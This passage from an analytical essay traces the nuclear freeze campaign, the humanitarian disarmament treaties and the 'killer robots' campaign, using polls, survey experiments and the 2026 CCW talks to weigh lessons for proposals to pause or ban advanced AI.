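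Opponents also attacked the people behind the campaign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* records that in November 1982 Reagan said the Soviet Union saw an advantage in a peace movement built around a freeze, though he added that most of those involved were sincere. Soon afterwards, Time published a poll by Yankelovich, Skelly and White in which 39% agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. In the same poll, 32% saw the movement as a genuine grassroots drive, down from 38% in June. The drop was modest, and the poll can't show that Reagan caused it.

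### Disputes among the campaigners

The sociologist Robert Benford studied disarmament groups in Texas during the 1980s. His paper *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993) distinguishes disputes over what the problem is, what to do about it, and how to present it so that the public responds, and the freeze campaign had all three.

Some pacifists disagreed with Forsberg about what the problem was. They thought the danger was that nuclear weapons existed at all, and that the United States had a duty to dismantle its own because it had invented them. A mutual freeze would have treated both superpowers as equally responsible and left tens of thousands of warheads in place. One member of a group that practiced civil disobedience recalls in Waging Nonviolence suspecting that the freeze campaign cared more about halting the arms race than about abolishing the weapons.

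Freeze campaigners also argued about methods. The campaign's leaders avoided civil disobedience, and some activists eventually set up a separate group, American Peace Test, to protest at the Nevada nuclear test site. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) describes another disagreement, over when to enter national politics. The organizers had originally planned to build local support first because they thought going to Washington too early would do harm. Once members of Congress had introduced their own freeze resolutions, the organizers felt they couldn't leave the issue to politicians.

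The word "freeze" was mild enough to appeal to people who would never have joined a march for disarmament, but some activists thought this mildness led the public to settle for less. One reader of the Waging Nonviolence article argued decades later that the campaign had lured Americans into accepting arms control instead of disarmament, and that Reagan could then satisfy many of them by retiring obsolete weapons. Another reader, who had been an intern at the War Resisters League in 1984, recalled that people in the office there considered the demand moderate but thought it led millions to question American foreign policy for the first time.

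Benford concluded that such disputes can help a movement as well as hurt it. They use up time and drive people away, but they can also produce groups that suit different supporters. The disputes over the freeze seem to have had some of both effects. Pacifists who disliked the freeze mostly cooperated with the campaign anyway, according to the same former intern, and some of them ran its local branches.

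### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

Cortright argues that the freeze succeeded even though no president adopted it. Before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and changed Soviet policy, Reagan had already softened his language about nuclear war and offered to negotiate. Activists also helped persuade Congress to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50 and, in 1992, to stop paying for nuclear tests. The historian Lawrence Wittner likewise gives the worldwide antinuclear movement much of the credit for the restraint of those years. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that domestic pressure led the Reagan administration to negotiate sooner than it had planned.

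Others think politicians absorbed the movement. The political scientist David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that the freeze grew quickly partly because experts and politicians whom Reagan had shut out of policy supported it. He says they then softened its demand, and the administration could answer them by resuming talks. Graham, describing the same process from the public's side, says the movement surged when Reagan took arms control off the agenda and faded when he put it back. The historian Henry Maar writes that Reagan's 1984 defeat of Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze, did the campaign "irreparable damage."

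The two views conflict less than they appear to. Knopf's claim is about whether Reagan negotiated, and the evidence for it is fairly good, because the START offer came while the movement was growing and well before Gorbachev took power. The evidence that the campaign produced the later treaties is much weaker. The START talks broke down at the end of 1983, although public support for arms control was still high, and Reagan signed no nuclear treaty until 1987, when he had a willing Soviet partner. Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, says the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut weapons by about 80%, but most of a reduction that large took several decades and more than one agreement.

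The freeze also fits poorly with Graham's own rule about public opinion. He argues that a policy with 70% to 79% support "causes" the political system to adopt it, but the freeze had 72% support and failed. His rule works better if the public really wanted some serious effort to end the arms race, which negotiations could provide without a freeze. A campaigner who needed the freeze itself would have had to show that people preferred it to START, which a simple question about support couldn't do.

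### How far the comparison with AI goes

Proposals for AI guardrails pose much the same problem for supporters of an AI pause as Reagan's proposed arms reductions did for freeze campaigners. AI companies' "limits" resemble START because both promise serious restraint but leave the important terms for later. Public opinion on SALT II suggests that a particular AI treaty could lose support as people learn its details, even while the idea of a treaty stays popular.

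Distrust of the other country may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In November 1985, 75% of Americans told ABC News and The Washington Post that the Soviets would try to cheat on a nuclear agreement, almost the same share as the 74% who didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement in the survey by America's New Majority Project. Two years later, half of Americans still agreed that the United States shouldn't sign arms limits because the Soviets wouldn't keep their word. Reagan signed a treaty that December anyway. It stationed inspectors at missile factories, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5.

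The comparison is weaker on what people would lose in a halt. Governments owned the warheads, so stopping production threatened some jobs and profits but would not have taken away anything the public used. A pause on advanced AI would affect private companies whose products more than a billion people use, and its opponents can point to cures and economic growth that people might lose.

How each country benefits from getting ahead also matters. Fear of nuclear war may have made inspections acceptable, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests, but Americans in 1982 also had a reason to think stopping was safe. In October of that year, 71% told Yankelovich, Skelly and White that the United States already had "enough nuclear weapons to protect ourselves", though the figure fell to 59% within months. The United States already had enough warheads to destroy the Soviet Union,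 so it gained little from building more. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a country that believes a more capable system would bring wealth or military power has no clear point at which it has enough.

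## Landmines, killer robots and the nuclear ban treaty

The nuclear freeze campaigners needed both Washington and Moscow to agree. Since the 1990s, disarmament campaigners have often tried to do without the great powers. They describe a weapon by what it does to its victims, make governments ashamed of owning it, and persuade willing countries to sign a ban. Campaigners call this humanitarian disarmament, and it has produced treaties on landmines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons. Since 2013 they have also tried it on autonomous weapons, which they call "killer robots". That campaign is probably the closest test so far of giving a dangerous use of AI a frightening name.

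### How campaigners turned governments against landmines

Armies had long treated the anti-personnel mine as an ordinary way to slow an enemy. In the early 1990s a handful of organizations, including Human Rights Watch, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German group Medico International, began to plan a campaign for a total ban, as Florini (1998) recounts in *The Impact of Transnational Civil Society*. A mine explodes under anyone who steps on it and stays armed after the army leaves, so the campaigners talked less about tactics than about farmers and children who had lost legs years after a war ended.

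*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) analyzes how the campaigners taught governments to see mines differently. They connected mines to something people already condemned, such as poison gas, a technique Price calls "grafting". They also reversed the burden of proof, so that a government had to explain why it still needed mines. People who want AI companies to prove a system safe before building it are attempting the same reversal.

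Diplomats first tried to deal with landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Their 1996 conference fell well short of a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign for a ban, says 121 countries signed it in Ottawa in December 1997 (Santa Clara University, *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*). The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea, didn't get it and stayed out. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

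About 160 countries now belong to the treaty, and its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The stigma also had some influence on countries outside the treaty. The United States has laid almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Even decades after it takes effect, a ban that leaves out a dangerous neighbor is open to the same objection as a pause that leaves out China.

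Price studied a single campaign, so his account can't show how much the focus on victims contributed to its success. It may also have helped that the Cold War had just ended and that many armies could give up mines without losing much.

### The nuclear ban treaty and a technology led by two countries

Campaigners then tried the approach on nuclear weapons. In 2013 and 2014, they and sympathetic governments held three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, where survivors of bombings and weapons tests described the effects. In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, owning, using or threatening to use them. More than 70 countries have since joined, but none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has.

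Supporters expect the stigma to work slowly, so nine years may be too soon to judge, but no country has yet given up a warhead because of the treaty. American support for joining is also less secure than the treaty's early popularity suggests, since official criticism reduced it by up to 19 points in the experiment described earlier. Campaigners acknowledge the difficulty in *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to strategy and messaging from Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which is subtitled "Strategies for Campaigning in Challenging Times".

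For superintelligence, the nuclear treaty is a closer precedent than the landmine treaty. A country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer whatever the great powers do. A country that gives up superintelligence is still exposed to anyone else's. If m countries outside a treaty each build one, and each has a chance p of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^m

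With the 20% used earlier for p and only the United States and China outside the treaty, this comes to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. It would be 36% whether 20 other countries had signed or 190. (The formula assumes that the two risks are independent.)

A treaty among willing countries could still do more about AI than the nuclear ban has done about warheads. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so smaller countries control supplies that both the United States and China need. But using that control would turn a moral campaign into an embargo, and both governments would surely fight it.

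Stigma might also influence companies directly. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States never joined the 2008 treaty banning them. But the government kept its stocks, and in 2023 it sent some to Ukraine.

Superintelligence has no victims yet, so it is hard to describe it by the harm it does to people. But in 1995, governments in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had put them into regular use. The military powers thought these lasers were cruel and had little use for them, whereas they would have many uses for superintelligence.

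### Does the name "killer robots" frighten people?

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London in April 2013. Critics soon accused the campaign of scaremongering. Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that it relied on "scare tactics" and that the "killer robots" meme was central to them.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether wording affects opinion in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she describes in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* Half of them read a question about autonomous "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A later question about the campaign for a ban used "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other. Overall, 55% opposed the weapons, 26% favored them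 and 18% weren't sure, while 53% supported the campaign. Carpenter found almost no difference between the wordings and concluded that people were afraid of killer robots because the robots themselves are scary.

The survey could have missed a modest effect. With 500 people per wording and opposition near 55%, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 500 ) = 6.2 points

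The name could have moved opinion by four or five points in either direction without the study reliably detecting it. But the result makes it unlikely that the name created the majority against the weapons. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 2,100 people per wording.

In 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller analysis, which they summarize for Good Authority, a political science website. It also covers 1,000 Americans and may well use the same survey, so it shouldn't count as a second independent test. Respondents said which popular films and series they had seen, including some about murderous machines. Half did this before answering questions on autonomous weapons, so they would have had science fiction in mind, and half did it afterwards.

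Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of it. The researchers couldn't randomize how much science fiction people had seen, so something else about these viewers may explain their opposition. This group was also small.

Some readers of Carpenter's post about the 2013 survey on the blog Duck of Minerva had the opposite worry from McNeal's, that a comic-book name would make a serious problem easy to mock. The survey found no sign of that among the public either, but it didn't include diplomats or generals, whose mockery would matter more.

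Carpenter also reported that campaigners told her the label was mainly meant to attract the media, and that it seemed to have worked. A survey experiment can't detect this benefit because everyone in it has to read about the weapons, whatever they are called. Outside a survey, many people would never have heard of "lethal autonomous weapons systems". A vivid name could therefore help a campaign a good deal by getting it into the news, even if it doesn't persuade anyone already paying attention. But no one has measured how much extra coverage this name brought.

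### What changes people's minds about the weapons

Changing the circumstances affected support more than changing the name. In a 2016 study, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a version of Carpenter's question and gave some respondents reasons why the weapons might be needed, such as that they would protect American troops or worked better than the alternatives. Without these reasons, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% weren't sure, according to Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

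The threat of a rival had a similar effect. In a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said people's moral qualms went away when they heard that adversaries were already developing and using the technology. This is the race counterframe again, applied to a kind of AI that most people disliked at first.

Carpenter, who wrote the Duck of Minerva critique, objected that Horowitz's scenarios were one-sided because they gave people reasons to accept the weapons and none described robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. In her view, an unprompted question is the best guide to public opinion. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that he had challenged people's opposition to find out how firm it was. He pointed out that some respondents read that the weapons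 were no more effective than other weapons, and said he strongly suspected that describing them as worse would increase opposition.

Carpenter and Horowitz were both right, but they answered different questions. Carpenter measured opinion before people heard any arguments, while Horowitz measured how far one side's arguments could move it, which is useful to know because armies will certainly make those arguments. Neither study shows what people think after hearing both sides. Before any arguments, 68% of respondents who took a side opposed the weapons in Carpenter's survey and 56% did in Horowitz's, perhaps because Horowitz used a convenience sample and Carpenter used one matched to the population.

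Later researchers tested some of what Horowitz had left out. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment that gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets. People in all four countries responded similarly to this information. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

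Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that whether opposition to a weapon lasts depends partly on whether people object to what the weapon is or to what it might do. Opponents of landmines argued that mines couldn't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and opponents of autonomous weapons borrowed the argument. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the German researchers Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer warn that software may learn to make this distinction, and that the weapons would then become acceptable. They would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, which better software wouldn't fix.

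Demands to halt AI "until it is proven safe" have the same weakness, if it is one. They stop persuading people who believe the proof, even if the proof is bad. That is how the demand should work for someone whose only objection to superintelligence is that it is dangerous, but someone who thinks people shouldn't build it even if it is safe would need a different argument.

### Military AI in nine countries

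"Killer robots" also covers only a small part of what armies do with AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defense system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

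People in every country were least comfortable with the defense system, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. They were considerably more comfortable with the other five uses, including the two in which AI helps humans choose whom to attack.

The researchers then looked at which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses combined. The figures below show how many points higher or lower support was on the seven-point scale for each additional point on the attitude.

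| Attitude | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Machines should never decide to kill | −0.01 |

People who rated AI's benefits two points higher were, on average, 0.9 points more supportive of military AI. Being two points more morally opposed to lethal machines made almost no difference. That opposition mattered for support of the autonomous defense system taken alone, but less than general views of AI's benefits did.

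Surprisingly, people who thought AI was riskier were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may see AI as powerful and want their own side to have it. A simpler possible explanation is that some respondents pick high numbers for every question. That would push up all of these figures, including the one for moral opposition, and could hide a real negative effect. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show what causes what.

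If the main finding holds, opinion on military AI depends more on how people feel about the AI they use every day than on their fear of killer robots. None of the questions mentioned a pause, but the same could be true of support for one. If so, a good or bad year for chatbots might affect that support more than any name campaigners choose.

### Thirteen years of talks

In November 2013, only seven months after the campaign started, the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) describes widespread media coverage after more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter warning of an arms race.

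By the autumn of 2026 most governments sided with the campaigners. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). When the CCW's members met in Geneva that November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations.

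The conference became an argument over words. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International describes the last night. The draft first called for a "framework protocol", then a "protocol", and finally an "instrument" that might contain binding and non-binding parts. At around 2 a.m. it still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

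| | What the CCW's members agreed to do | Will the result bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument" | Left open |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 | Left open |

The 2023 wording comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Governments have therefore moved in three years from drafting parts of an agreement to drafting a whole one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could still end up optional.

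### Did the name matter?

The name probably helped the campaign get noticed, and there is little sign that it hurt. But it can't explain why the talks have produced so little, because the same name was in use when 163 countries voted for the UN resolution and when Russia rejected the word "negotiate" three weeks later.

The forum's rules explain that difference much better. Any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. If each had a 99% chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, all of them would agree only 0.99¹²⁸ = 28% of the time. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left this forum after one failure, while the killer robots campaign stayed for ten years. It attributes part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic.

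| Weapon | Who had to agree | Result | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | All CCW members | Ban in 1995 | Joined |
| Landmines | Willing countries | Ban in 1997 | Stayed out |
| Cluster munitions | Willing countries | Ban in 2008 | Stayed out |
| Nuclear weapons | A majority at a UN conference | Ban in 2017 | Stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons | All CCW members | No ban so far | The US and Russia resisted binding rules |

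In these cases, whether there was a treaty depended on the forum, and whether the great powers joined depended on the weapon's military value. They accepted only the ban on a weapon they didn't want. A treaty banned anti-personnel mines within a few years, even though "anti-personnel mine" is a much duller name than "killer robot". Five cases are too few to rule out some influence from names, especially because campaigners chose different tactics in each.

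Autonomous weapons were also unusually hard to define, because autonomy is a function that programmers can add to many kinds of weapon, rather than a distinct object like a landmine. In IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer therefore argue that governments can't ban autonomous weapons as a category and should instead require human control over the choice of targets. The name "killer robots" may have made this problem worse by suggesting a kind of machine, although campaigners also asked for human control. "Superintelligence" was similarly hard to define in the Sanders-Casar bill.

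Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists the ability to reframe an issue as only one factor in a successful security campaign. The others include money, strong partners and uncertainty among governments about what policy to adopt. Russia and the United States had little such uncertainty in Geneva.

Løvold wants the countries that support a treaty to write one somewhere else, as Canada did with landmines. They would no longer need Russia's consent, but they would probably end up with a treaty that neither Russia nor the United States had signed.
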